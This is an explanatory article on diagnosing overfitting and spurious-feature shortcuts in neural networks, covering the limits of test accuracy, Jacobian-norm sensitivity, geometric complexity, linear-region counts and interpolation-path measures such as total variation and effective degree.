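# Detecting overfitting and spurious correlations from a neural network's learned function

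## What accuracy misses and what it means to measure a function

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, and training changes them step by step until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network computes one mapping from inputs to outputs, called its *learned function*. Two networks can agree on every training example and still compute very different functions, because even a million examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

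Developers usually judge a learned function by its accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly. *Training accuracy* is that share on the examples used to set the weights, and *test accuracy* is the share on examples the developers held back. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the standard formal version. It assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution D over pairs of an input x and a label y. The true risk of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example, L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]. Its empirical error L_S(h) is the fraction it mislabels in the training sample S. Nobody can compute the true risk because D is unknown, so developers estimate it with a test set. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the true risk and the empirical error. In terms of accuracy, it is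 training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a network with 100% on its training examples and 86% on new ones has a gap of 14 points.

A learned function can go wrong in two ways. *Overfitting* means fitting accidents of the training examples, so that performance is worse on new examples from the same source. A *shortcut* is a rule that scores well on the usual test set by using a *spurious feature*. This is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the network. The intended rule would use a *core feature*, whose relation to the label holds in both settings.

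### What perfect training accuracy says

In 2016, the usual explanation for why large networks do well on new data was either the type of network or regularisation, the penalties and data tricks that developers add to discourage memorising. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation by training standard networks on random labels. They randomly assigned a class to every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the training settings the same as for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels even though no pattern connected them to the images.

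| Network (no regularisation) | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 units | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 units | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When the researchers corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily towards the level expected from guessing as more labels were corrupted.

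Training accuracy is nearly the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell what a network has learned. It doesn't distinguish recognition from pure memorising, or even the Inception network from the fully connected one, whose test accuracy is 33 points lower when both are trained on true labels.

A network can fit every training example and still do well on new ones, as the true-label Inception row in the table shows. The literature now calls this benign interpolation. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out a problem with using the gap as a score. Suppose the labels contain noise, so that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new examples. A network that fits its training set perfectly has an empirical error of zero, so its gap equals its true risk, which is at least q however much data it is trained on. With 10% unavoidable noise, a network with a gap of 10 points can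 therefore already be as accurate as any classifier could be.

### Overfitting shows on fresh data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Many rules fit the training set, but some of them fail on new data from the same source (*in-distribution* data), and these are overfitted. Of the rules that remain, shortcuts are the ones that fail on data from a different source (*out-of-distribution* data).

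The direct way to find overfitting is to collect fresh in-distribution examples and count the errors. With 10,000 examples, a measured accuracy of 86% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. A more sophisticated measurement of the function is unlikely to be a better test of whether performance drops on new data.

Other measurements are useful when fresh examples are missing or compromised. With 100 test examples instead of 10,000, the margin of error grows to about 7 points, which is larger than most differences between candidate networks. A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers who compare hundreds of versions on the same examples and keep the winner each time end up fitting their choices to those examples.

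Accuracy can also miss leakage, where the test set overlaps with the training set in ways that are hard to see. In *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, a classifier of brain scans made no errors on its internal test set. The researchers had removed byte-identical files, but the collection came without patient identifiers, so they could not rule out that neighbouring slices of one person's scan were in both the training and test sets. They warn that a perfect score under those conditions calls for suspicion.

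Accuracy is a single number, even when it is measured on a large, clean test set. It does not show which inputs the function behaves erratically around or what kind of erratic behaviour occurs there, and a developer may want to know both.

### A shortcut passes the same test

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays to detect fractures. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen fracture image above a randomly chosen image without one. A perfect AUC is 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.78 on ordinary test images, which makes it look moderately useful.

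However, X-rays contain information about more than bones. From the pixels, networks of the same design predicted the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. Such variables correlate with fractures, and hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image did.

The researchers then built test sets in which patients with and without fractures resembled each other. Matching on age and sex hardly changed the detector's score (0.76). Also matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. When they added hospital variables, including the scanner, the score fell to 0.52, with a confidence interval that included chance performance. Anything the network had learned about the fractures themselves was too little to measure. Because the researchers matched many variables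 together, the drop can't be attributed to the scanner alone. A different research group's hip-fracture network stayed at 0.99 after a similar procedure, though with fewer variables available to match, so the failure is not inherent to the task.

The ordinary test set could not have revealed any of this, because test accuracy is an average over inputs from D. Two functions that give the same answers on those inputs get the same score, however large the test set is and whatever they do elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example in which a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so a rule about shape and a rule about position agreed on every training image and every in-distribution test image. A standard fully connected network learned the position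 rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect artery disease in photoacoustic images, which map tissue using light pulses and ultrasound. The images came from two devices of the same model, and the team varied how strongly the device correlated with disease in the training data, from not at all to completely, to control how useful the device was as a shortcut. A network trained at a correlation of −0.5 did well when that correlation was as strong or stronger in the test data, and got steadily worse as it weakened or reversed. When the training correlation was complete, the predictions depended only on the device.

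With no correlation in training, performance held steady across all the test sets, even though the device could still be identified from the images with an AUROC (the same measure as AUC) of 1.0. A spurious feature can therefore be plainly visible in the input without the learned function depending on it. The important quantity is *reliance*, which is how much the output changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed.

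A shortcut can raise test accuracy or leave it unchanged. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe skin-lesion photographs on which doctors had drawn ink marks around growths they judged cancerous. The marks carry some of the doctors' knowledge, so a network that ignores them should score lower on the usual test, and choosing the network with the best test accuracy then favors the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues argue that, more often, many functions tie on test accuracy, some with the shortcut and some without, and chance factors such as the random starting weights determine which one training produces.

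Language models with nearly the same test accuracy can perform very differently on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the usual evaluation set was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run. They then tested the models on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

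### Why measure the function and not the weights

If accuracy is too coarse, one could look for signs of overfitting in the network's weights. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) considers people who download a published model and have its weights but neither its training data nor any held-out scores. It proposes certain isolated spikes in the statistics of the weight matrices as a warning sign. Such a spike can be harmless, and the weights alone don't show whether it is, so the method tests the spike's effect on the network's function by running random data through the network and comparing the outputs with and without the spike.

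There is a more basic difficulty, which is that many different sets of weights produce the same function. Most modern image networks use units of a type called ReLU, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Doubling the input of such a unit exactly doubles its output. Now take a network with two layers of weights, f(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x), double the first layer and halve the second:

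½W₂ · ReLU(2W₁x) = ½ · 2 · W₂ · ReLU(W₁x) = f(x).

Every input gets the same output as before, so training accuracy, test accuracy and any shortcuts the network has learned stay the same. The weights do change, which generally alters their overall size (the *norm*) and can alter *sharpness*, a popular measure of how fast the training loss rises when the weights change slightly.

A network with two weights shows how. It has one weight in each layer, a and b, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. For positive a, the squared error is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. The steepest curvature of the error there is 2(a² + b²). The networks with a = b = 1, with a = 2 and b = ½, and with a = 10 and b = 0.1 all compute the same function, but their curvatures are 4, 8.5 and about 200.

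Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved the general version in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. At any minimum of the training loss in a network of this kind where the curvature is nonzero in at least one direction, one can choose the scaling factor to make the steepest curvature arbitrarily large without changing the function. Another common definition of flatness, the volume of the surrounding region in which the loss stays nearly constant, cannot rank minima because that volume is infinite for all of them.

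Researchers have since built sharpness measures that rescaling does not affect, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) uses two of them. Such measures answer the objection about scaling, but their record of predicting generalisation is mixed.

A *function-level diagnostic* avoids the problem because it depends on the learned function and not on the particular weights behind it, so two networks that compute the same function must get the same score. However, nobody can inspect the function at every possible input. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and any practical measurement covers only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

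### Three choices in every diagnostic

Measuring a function requires choosing which inputs to probe. These can include training examples, fresh examples, slightly disturbed copies, blends of two examples, and examples with one feature deliberately edited. Each kind of input leaves something untested. An equal blend of two photographs, for example, is a double exposure that no camera in normal use would produce, and the function's behaviour there may or may not matter in practice. To expose a shortcut, the probes must include inputs on which the spurious feature no longer accompanies the core feature. If stars stay in their usual corners in every probe, the measurements can't show whether the function relies on position or shape. D'Amour and colleagues describe several ways to do this: scoring subgroups of the test set separately, drawing a test set from a deliberately altered source, or changing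 a single example and observing the output.

The next decision is which output to measure. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the prediction. A change to the network can affect some of these outputs and not others. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, note that doubling the last layer alone doubles the margin between the logits without changing any predicted class. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the leading probability rises from 73% to 88%. The doubled network would be twice as sensitive by a measure of how steeply the logits vary, though it makes exactly the same predictions.

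Probabilities can also change very little when the logits change a lot. If the gap between two logits falls from 10 to 5, the leading probability falls by less than one percentage point. The predicted class doesn't change until the gap crosses zero.

The last step is to summarize thousands of readings as a single number that can be compared across networks. Two recent methods both examine the straight line of blended inputs between two data points, but they summarize it differently. Li and colleagues read the predicted class along the line and count the separate stretches with one label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, fit a polynomial to the numerical outputs and score it by how much weight falls on its higher-degree terms. Both methods then average over many lines. Averaging works well for a defect spread thinly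 over the whole input space, but it can hide one that is severe and rare. A low score is also not always a good sign, because although overfitting tends to make a function more irregular, a shortcut can make it simpler.

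## Sensitivity around individual data points

One of the simplest ways to probe a learned function is to change a single input slightly and measure how much the output changes. A network that has memorised its training images individually may have to change its output abruptly between them, and some of these abrupt changes can occur close to the images. The measurement needs no labels, so developers can apply it to any inputs they have.

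### From derivatives to average sensitivity

Derivatives measure how strongly a network's outputs respond to very small changes in its input. A CIFAR-10 classifier takes in 3,072 numbers and returns ten, so at each image it has 30,720 derivatives, one for each pair of an input and an output. The *Jacobian* J is the table of these derivatives, and its entry J_ij is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, or *Jacobian norm* for short, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

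This norm measures how strongly the output reacts to random noise, on average. Suppose every input receives its own small Gaussian noise δ_j, with mean zero and variance ε. Output i then changes by about Σ_j J_ij δ_j. Squaring this sum produces terms of the form J_ij² δ_j², along with cross terms that multiply the noise in two different inputs. The cross terms average out to zero because the noise in one input is independent of the noise in another, and each δ_j² averages ε. Adding up over all outputs gives

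E‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ ε · Σ_ij J_ij² = ε‖J‖_F².

If a function has one output and two inputs, and its derivatives at some point are 3 and 4, its Jacobian norm there is 5. Adding noise with a variance of 0.0001 (a standard deviation of 0.01) to each input gives an expected squared change of 0.0025 in the output, so the output typically moves by about 0.05.

The norm averages over directions, so it doesn't show whether the function is slightly sensitive in many directions or very sensitive in one. A Jacobian that responds with strength 1 in each of 100 independent directions has a norm of 10, and so does one that responds with strength 10 in a single direction. Random noise moves both outputs equally far on average, but a change in the worst direction can move the second output ten times as far as the first. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) therefore looks at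 how sensitivity is spread over directions, and summarizes the spread as an "effective rank". It plots the spread for four image models, one of which, Barlow Twins, is about equally sensitive in all directions.

### Evidence from fully connected networks

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) is the founding study of the Jacobian norm as a sign of overfitting. They trained fully connected networks with randomly drawn settings, from 1 to 65,536 units wide and from 2 to 65 layers deep, with five types of unit and five training algorithms. The main comparison used the 2,160 networks that reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, so each network's generalisation gap equals its test error.

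The number of weights was a poor guide to the gap, and a network of the largest size generalised best. The Jacobian norm, which Novak and colleagues computed from the class probabilities and averaged over the test images, was a much better guide. Networks with a larger norm tended to have a larger gap, and the same relationship held on the other image datasets they tried, including CIFAR-100.

A correlation across such varied networks could come from some other setting that affects both quantities. To narrow this down, Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that were alike in every setting but one:

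- One network had the true labels and the other had random ones.
- One trained with data augmentation, meaning randomly shifted and flipped copies of the images, and the other without.
- One used ReLU units and the other used units whose output levels off.
- One updated its weights after small batches of images, and the other used all 50,000 images for each update, which also meant a different training algorithm.

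In all four comparisons, the setting with the smaller gap also had the smaller Jacobian norm. Augmentation needed an extra check because few augmented networks reach 100% training accuracy, and lower training accuracy shrinks the gap by itself. The augmented networks had higher test accuracy than those trained without augmentation, so the smaller gap was a real improvement.

A network's sensitivity depends strongly on where it is measured. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on MNIST's handwritten digits and measured its sensitivity, as the Jacobian norm, along an ellipse through three training images. The norm dropped sharply near each image and rose in between. This pattern was stronger when the images showed different digits than when they showed the same one. Along random ellipses, far from real data, the norm stayed uniform. An average over random inputs would therefore describe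 a part of the function that users will never encounter. Novak and colleagues make the same point with the functions x³·sin(x) and x. The first looks much more complex, but it is almost exactly zero between −0.01 and 0.01.

The networks were all fully connected, which is unusual for images, and the test images came from the same source as the training images. The study is good evidence that the norm correlates with overfitting in networks of this kind. It is not evidence about shortcuts, since a network that uses one can have a small generalization gap.

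### Logits or probabilities

Novak and colleagues also plotted the Jacobian norm of individual test images against the loss, the penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. Most of the images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

For example, suppose a function has one input x, its logit is kx, and the probability of class 1 is p = sigmoid(kx) = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). The derivative of the logit is k everywhere, but the derivative of the probability is k·p·(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

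| k | Logit derivative | p at x = 1 | Derivative of p at x = 1 | Derivative of p at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |

Both functions predict class 1 for every positive x and class 0 for every negative x. At x = 1, raising k from 2 to 10 makes the logit five times as sensitive to x but the probability about 460 times less sensitive. At x = 0, where the prediction flips, both become five times as sensitive.

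Now suppose the point at x = 1 belongs to class 0. The function with k = 10 gives the wrong class a probability of almost 1, and its loss is 10, compared to 2.1 for k = 2. Yet that probability barely changes when x changes slightly. The softmax formula for more than two classes flattens out in the same way. If the logits are about equally steep at all images, as Novak and colleagues assume, the derivatives of the correct class's probability p have a combined size roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This is largest at p = ½ and tiny for images the network classifies confidently, whether correctly or incorrectly.

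The probability version of the norm therefore partly measures how uncertain the network's predictions are. This may be why it works. A network that fits its training set perfectly usually classifies those images with high confidence, so the test images it classifies with low confidence are often the ones it gets wrong. Novak and colleagues report that the logit version predicted test performance less well. However, overconfidence also lowers the probability norm. Scaling up the last layer leaves every predicted class unchanged but reduces the average of this norm if most test points lie far from the boundary. Two networks whose typical confidence differs are hard to compare with either version.

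### Geometric complexity

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, use the logits and the training images. They define the *geometric complexity* of a learned function f over a dataset D as the mean squared Jacobian norm:

GC(f, D) = (1/|D|) · Σ_{x in D} ‖∇_x f(x)‖_F².

A constant function scores zero. A linear function f(x) = Ax + b has the same Jacobian everywhere, so it scores ‖A‖_F² on any dataset. In the sigmoid example, the scores are 4 for k = 2 and 100 for k = 10.

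Geometric complexity gets its name from the length of a curve. In *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021) fitted ten points on a line with a network of three layers of 300 units. The network could represent a curve with thousands of linear pieces, but the curve it learned was close to the shortest path through the points. The length of a curve is the integral of √(1 + f′(x)²), and for gentle slopes √(1 + f′(x)²) is about 1 + f′(x)²/2. The extra length compared with a flat line is therefore about half the integral of the squared slope, a quantity called the *Dirichlet energy*. With many inputs, the volume of the function's graph replaces length, and the squared Jacobian norm replaces the squared slope. Integrating over thousands of dimensions is impractical, so the measure uses an average over data points instead.

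Both steps lose something. The approximation exaggerates the length of steep stretches. At a slope of 0.1 it is nearly exact (both lengths round to 1.005), but at a slope of 3 it gives 5.5 when the true length is 3.16.

Replacing the integral with an average over the data is a bigger change. The integral would be a bad measure of overfitting. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, 2026) shows that models built from products of one-dimensional curves can fit every training point perfectly with an exponentially small Dirichlet energy. For example, suppose a function is zero everywhere except for a pyramid of height 1 over one training point, reaching 0.1 in each direction. Its sides have a slope of 10. With ten inputs, the pyramid covers 0.2¹⁰ of the unit cube, so its energy is 100 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.00001. A function made of such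 pyramids has only memorised its data, but its energy is low because it is flat across nearly all of the space. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos propose adding up the energy in small cubes around the training points instead.

In their 2022 experiments, Dherin and colleagues mostly trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, from 0.005 to 0.2. Every network reached zero training loss, but those with higher learning rates had lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Smaller batches had the same effect, and penalties on the size of the weights also lowered the complexity. With Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each weight's updates, the effect of batch size was unclear.

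Dherin and colleagues also varied the width of the network from 1 to 128. The test loss fell, rose around the widths where the network became just large enough to fit its training data, and then fell again, a pattern called "double descent". Geometric complexity followed a similar curve. Plotting test loss against geometric complexity gave a noisy U shape, with the lowest loss at an intermediate complexity. The least complex networks did worse, which makes sense because a function can vary little simply by failing to capture the pattern.

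Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity fell as they mislabelled more of the training images, up to 25%. This seems to contradict Novak and colleagues, who found that random labels raised the Jacobian norm. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Dherin and colleagues measured complexity at peak test accuracy, when a network has usually not yet fitted many of the wrong labels, whereas Novak and colleagues' random-label networks had fitted all of them. The studies also measured different outputs and used different images and types of network, so timing may not be the whole explanation. Still, a developer who wants to know whether the final network has overfitted should measure that network rather than an earlier version.

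### Counting linear regions

A derivative describes the slope at a point but not how soon the slope changes. In a ReLU network, the slope changes only when some unit switches between passing its input on and returning zero. The switches divide the input space into *linear regions*, and the function is exactly linear inside each one. (These are different from the regions that share a predicted class, since one class can cover a great many linear regions.)

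Novak and colleagues counted the switches, which they call *transitions*, along a closed path near each test image. The path runs through copies of the image shifted sideways, to stay close to realistic inputs. In the paired comparisons, the network with the smaller gap also had fewer transitions when the two networks differed in labels, augmentation or type of unit, but not when they differed in batch size. Across all 2,160 networks, the count had no general correlation with the gap. The count mostly reflects network size, because a network with more units has more of them to switch.

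Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define a smoother version. They add a little Gaussian noise to each unit's bias, the constant that sets its switching point, and measure the average amount of boundary between linear regions in a tiny ball around an input, divided by the ball's volume. *Local complexity* is the average of this density over the data. They show that the density at an input equals a sum over units. A unit contributes more if the value fed into it changes steeply at that input and is close to its switching point, and it contributes nothing if its signal can't reach the output.

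They then prove that local complexity limits how steep the function can be on average over the data. Leaving out some correction terms, the bound is

average gradient norm ≤ LC · C / (L · c),

where LC is the local complexity, L is the number of layers, c depends on the amount of noise, and C is the largest factor by which the layers after any given one can amplify a change. (Patel and Montúfar call the average gradient norm "total variation", a term that more often means the summed rises and falls along a path.) Few boundaries near the data therefore imply a gentle function, unless later layers amplify strongly. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, both quantities fell late in training, and the network became harder to fool with deliberately altered images. In other settings they found that the two moved in more complicated ways. They have no bound on the generalisation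 gap and name it as a direction for future work.

Strictly speaking, neither measure depends only on the learned function. Adding a unit that feeds into nothing leaves the function unchanged but adds transitions. Local complexity isn't affected by such a unit, but it depends on the size of the bias noise relative to the weights, so rescaling the layers can change the score without changing the function. The Jacobian norm and geometric complexity don't have this problem.

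### How far the Jacobian's prediction reaches

The Jacobian describes the effect of infinitely small disturbances, while real ones have a size. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the Jacobian's predictions break down as disturbances grow. They tested seven current image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, including the classic ResNet-50, newer transformer designs, and models such as CLIP that learned from images with captions. They added random noise patterns of increasing strength to 1,000 images and compared the output's actual movement with the Jacobian's prediction. They counted the prediction as broken once the squared size of the movement was off by more than about 10% or its direction clearly differed from the predicted one.

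The Jacobian's prediction typically became inaccurate at a pixel change between 0.05 levels (for CLIP) and 0.31 levels (for DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels) on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Rounding each pixel to a whole number when saving an image causes an error of about 0.29 levels. So in six of the seven encoders, the Jacobian is typically accurate only for changes smaller than the image file's rounding error.

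With noise beyond that range, the squared movement rose to 1.3 times the predicted value in ResNet-50 and 8 times in CLIP, then fell below the prediction somewhere between 4 and 20 levels. Two networks with equal Jacobian norms can therefore react quite differently to noise that a person could see. The correlation between the norm and the generalisation gap is an empirical finding and doesn't depend on how far the linear prediction holds. But a low norm is weak evidence of stability against visible noise, which should be tested directly by adding noise of the relevant strength and measuring the change.

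Adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to mislead it, greatly widens the gap between the movement the Jacobian predicts and the actual movement. In ResNet-50, it lowered the predicted squared movement by a factor of about 1,700. However, the prediction still broke down at about 0.2 levels, and the actual squared movement then climbed to 658 times the predicted value, compared with 2.6 times without adversarial training. Going by these medians, the peak squared movement relative to the noise fell by a factor of about 7, an improvement but a far smaller one than the Jacobian predicts.

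Szymkowiak and colleagues also compared networks trained on true and shuffled labels, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With true labels, the movement grew beyond the predicted size for 85% of test images. With shuffled labels, this happened for none of them, and the Jacobian's prediction held over a range 2.5 times as long. The network that had only memorised therefore behaved more linearly around test images, so local linearity can't be treated as a sign that a network has learned something real. Memorising networks may still have larger Jacobian norms, since the comparison measures how far the prediction holds rather than how large the Jacobian is.

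### Reading a high or a low value

A high Jacobian norm or geometric complexity means that the output changes quickly near the data. Among networks trained on the same task, with the same input scaling and the same choice of output, it is a reasonable warning of overfitting. No fixed threshold identifies an overfitted network, because storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 makes every derivative 255 times larger. The correct function may also be sensitive to small changes in the input. Novak and colleagues think the correlation with overfitting holds because natural image categories rarely depend on tiny changes in pixels, and they warn against extending it to tasks such as weather forecasting, where small differences in the input can matter.

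A low value is even harder to interpret. A constant function scores zero, and so does a program that has memorised every training image and returns the label of the one most similar to the input. A small enough change to the input doesn't change the program's output, unless two training images are exactly tied for most similar.

The derivative can also be small when a network relies entirely on a spurious feature. Suppose that x in the sigmoid example identifies the scanner that took an X-ray, with +1 for one model and −1 for the other, and that a network computes p = sigmoid(10x), ignoring the bones. The derivative of the probability is 0.0005 at every X-ray in the dataset, and so is its average over the test set. Yet switching the scanner from +1 to −1 for the same patient changes the predicted probability of a fracture from 0.99995 to 0.00005. The derivative is small at every X-ray because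 the function is steep only around x = 0, where there are no data.

Using the logits is of limited help. Their derivative is 10 in this example, but a network with k = 2 has a logit derivative of 2, even though it relies on the scanner just as completely and makes the same predictions. The Jacobian norm also sums over all inputs, so it tends to be lower for functions that use few of them. A function that depends on a single pixel with a slope of 1 has a norm of 1, while one that uses all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image with a slope of 0.05 each has a norm of about 2.8. If the single pixel is a spurious marker, the first function will fail when the marker disappears, despite its lower and apparently better score.

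## How the output varies on the path between two data points

The derivative at a data point doesn't reveal a steep change some distance away, such as the switch at x = 0 in the scanner example. A gradual move from one scanner setting to the other would cross that switch. Several diagnostics therefore follow the network's output along the straight line between two data points and score how much, or how irregularly, it varies.

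### From two inputs to a curve

These diagnostics share a procedure:

1. Draw two inputs, x₁ and x₂, from the dataset.
2. Blend them in many different proportions: x(α) = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, with α between 0 and 1. If a pixel has brightness 200 in x₁ and 100 in x₂, it has brightness 125 at α = 0.25.
3. Run the network on every blend and record the output.
4. Summarise the resulting curve as a number.
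5. Repeat for many pairs and average.

The blends form the *interpolation path*. Along this path, the network's output is a function of α alone instead of 3,072 pixel values, so it takes little compute to evaluate and is easy to plot.

*Gi and Pal Scores* (2021) blends training images to different degrees and plots the network's accuracy against the amount of blending. The Gi-score is the area between a curve built from this accuracy and one built from the accuracy of an ideal network, which stays at 100%. Scores based on blending predicted the generalisation gap better than scores based on added Gaussian noise.

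An older score used only the accuracy at an equal blend, α = ½. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) shows pairs of networks that this score can't distinguish. The networks in each pair had about the same accuracy at the midpoint but considerably different generalisation gaps, and the one with the larger gap lost accuracy faster as the blend approached the midpoint.

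The remaining scores in this section use the network's logits or probabilities, so they also measure output changes that don't alter the predicted class.

### Scoring the curve

*Total variation* adds up all the rises and falls of the output. With sample points x₁, x₂, …, x_r along the path, it is

TV = Σ_i |f(x_{i+1}) − f(x_i)|,

averaged over many paths. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used 200 paths with 100 points each. They chose training examples with different labels as endpoints, because the output between two examples with the same label is often constant. If a network has several outputs, they look at one randomly chosen output at a time. They also subtract the straight line that joins the predictions at the two ends, so a linear function scores zero.

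*Fourier complexity* treats the curve as a sum of waves. If |F(k)| is the strength of the wave that completes k cycles along the path, the score is the average frequency weighted by strength:

C = Σ_k k·|F(k)| / Σ_k |F(k)|, for k = 1, 2, …, K.

A curve with strength 3 at frequency 1 and strength 1 at frequency 5 has an average frequency, weighted by strength, of (3 × 1 + 1 × 5)/(3 + 1) = 2. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) applied this formula to grids of inputs to study networks with random weights, but it works equally well on a path.

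The usual discrete Fourier transform treats the path as one cycle of a repeating signal. If the output climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.9, the repeated signal then drops abruptly back to 0.1, which adds high frequencies that the function doesn't have. Teney and colleagues switched to total variation in 2025 because Fourier measures are delicate to implement. They compared the two on many networks trained on a tabular dataset, and the scores agreed closely.

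*Effective degree*, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses polynomials instead of waves. If the fitted polynomial has coefficients c₀, c₁, …, c_K, where c_k belongs to the term of degree k, then

ED = Σ_k k·|c_k| and ED_norm = Σ_k k·|c_k| / Σ_k |c_k|, for k = 0, 1, …, K.

The raw effective degree grows with the size of the output, and normalising it gives an average degree. An earlier measure in *Neural Redshift* weights polynomial coefficients by their degree in the same way. Effective degree gives very little weight to a negligible coefficient on the highest term. Such a coefficient would determine the ordinary algebraic degree, which makes algebraic degree a poor score for a fitted curve.

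### Computing effective degree

Zhang and colleagues place more sample points near the two ends of the path. They divide the range of angles from 0 to π into r equal slices, draw a random angle θ from each slice, and set α = ½(1 − cos θ). With r = 4 and each angle in the middle of its slice, the points are at α = 0.04, 0.31, 0.69 and 0.96. Polynomials of high degree that pass through evenly spaced points tend to oscillate widely near the ends, and the extra points there prevent this.

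If the network has many outputs, the method can first compress them using principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of outputs that vary most along the path. It then fits polynomials only to those combinations. ImageNet classifiers have 1,000 outputs, so fitting each one separately would be slow and noisy. The method computes new combinations for each path.

The fit uses Chebyshev polynomials on a rescaled position t = 2α − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The first two are T₀(t) = 1 and T₁(t) = t, and each later one follows from the two before it:

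T_{k+1}(t) = 2t·T_k(t) − T_{k−1}(t).

For example, the Chebyshev polynomials of degree 2 and 5 are T₂(t) = 2t² − 1 and T₅(t) = 16t⁵ − 20t³ + 5t. For t between −1 and 1, the degree-k polynomial T_k stays between −1 and 1 and swings from one limit to the other k times. Least squares then finds the coefficients c_k that minimise the squared distance between Σ c_k T_k(t) and the recorded outputs. The last step computes ED or ED_norm and averages it over outputs and pairs of data points.

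### Two curves with the same endpoints

Suppose two networks give the following probabilities of class 1 along the same path:

- Curve A: 0.5 + 0.4·T₁(t)
- Curve B: 0.5 + 0.3·T₁(t) + 0.1·T₅(t)

T₁ and T₅ both equal −1 at t = −1 and 1 at t = 1, so both curves start at 0.1 and end at 0.9. Accuracy at the two data points therefore can't distinguish them. Curve A is a straight line. Curve B rises to 0.36, dips to 0.29, climbs to 0.71, dips to 0.64 and rises again to 0.9.

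| | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the data points | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Effective degree, raw | 0.4 | 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Effective degree, normalised | 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 | 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 |
| Total variation | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| Total variation after subtracting the straight line | 0 | 1.01 |

Both curves cross 0.5 only once, at the midpoint, so the predicted class is the same for both at every point on the path, and only the numerical output differs.

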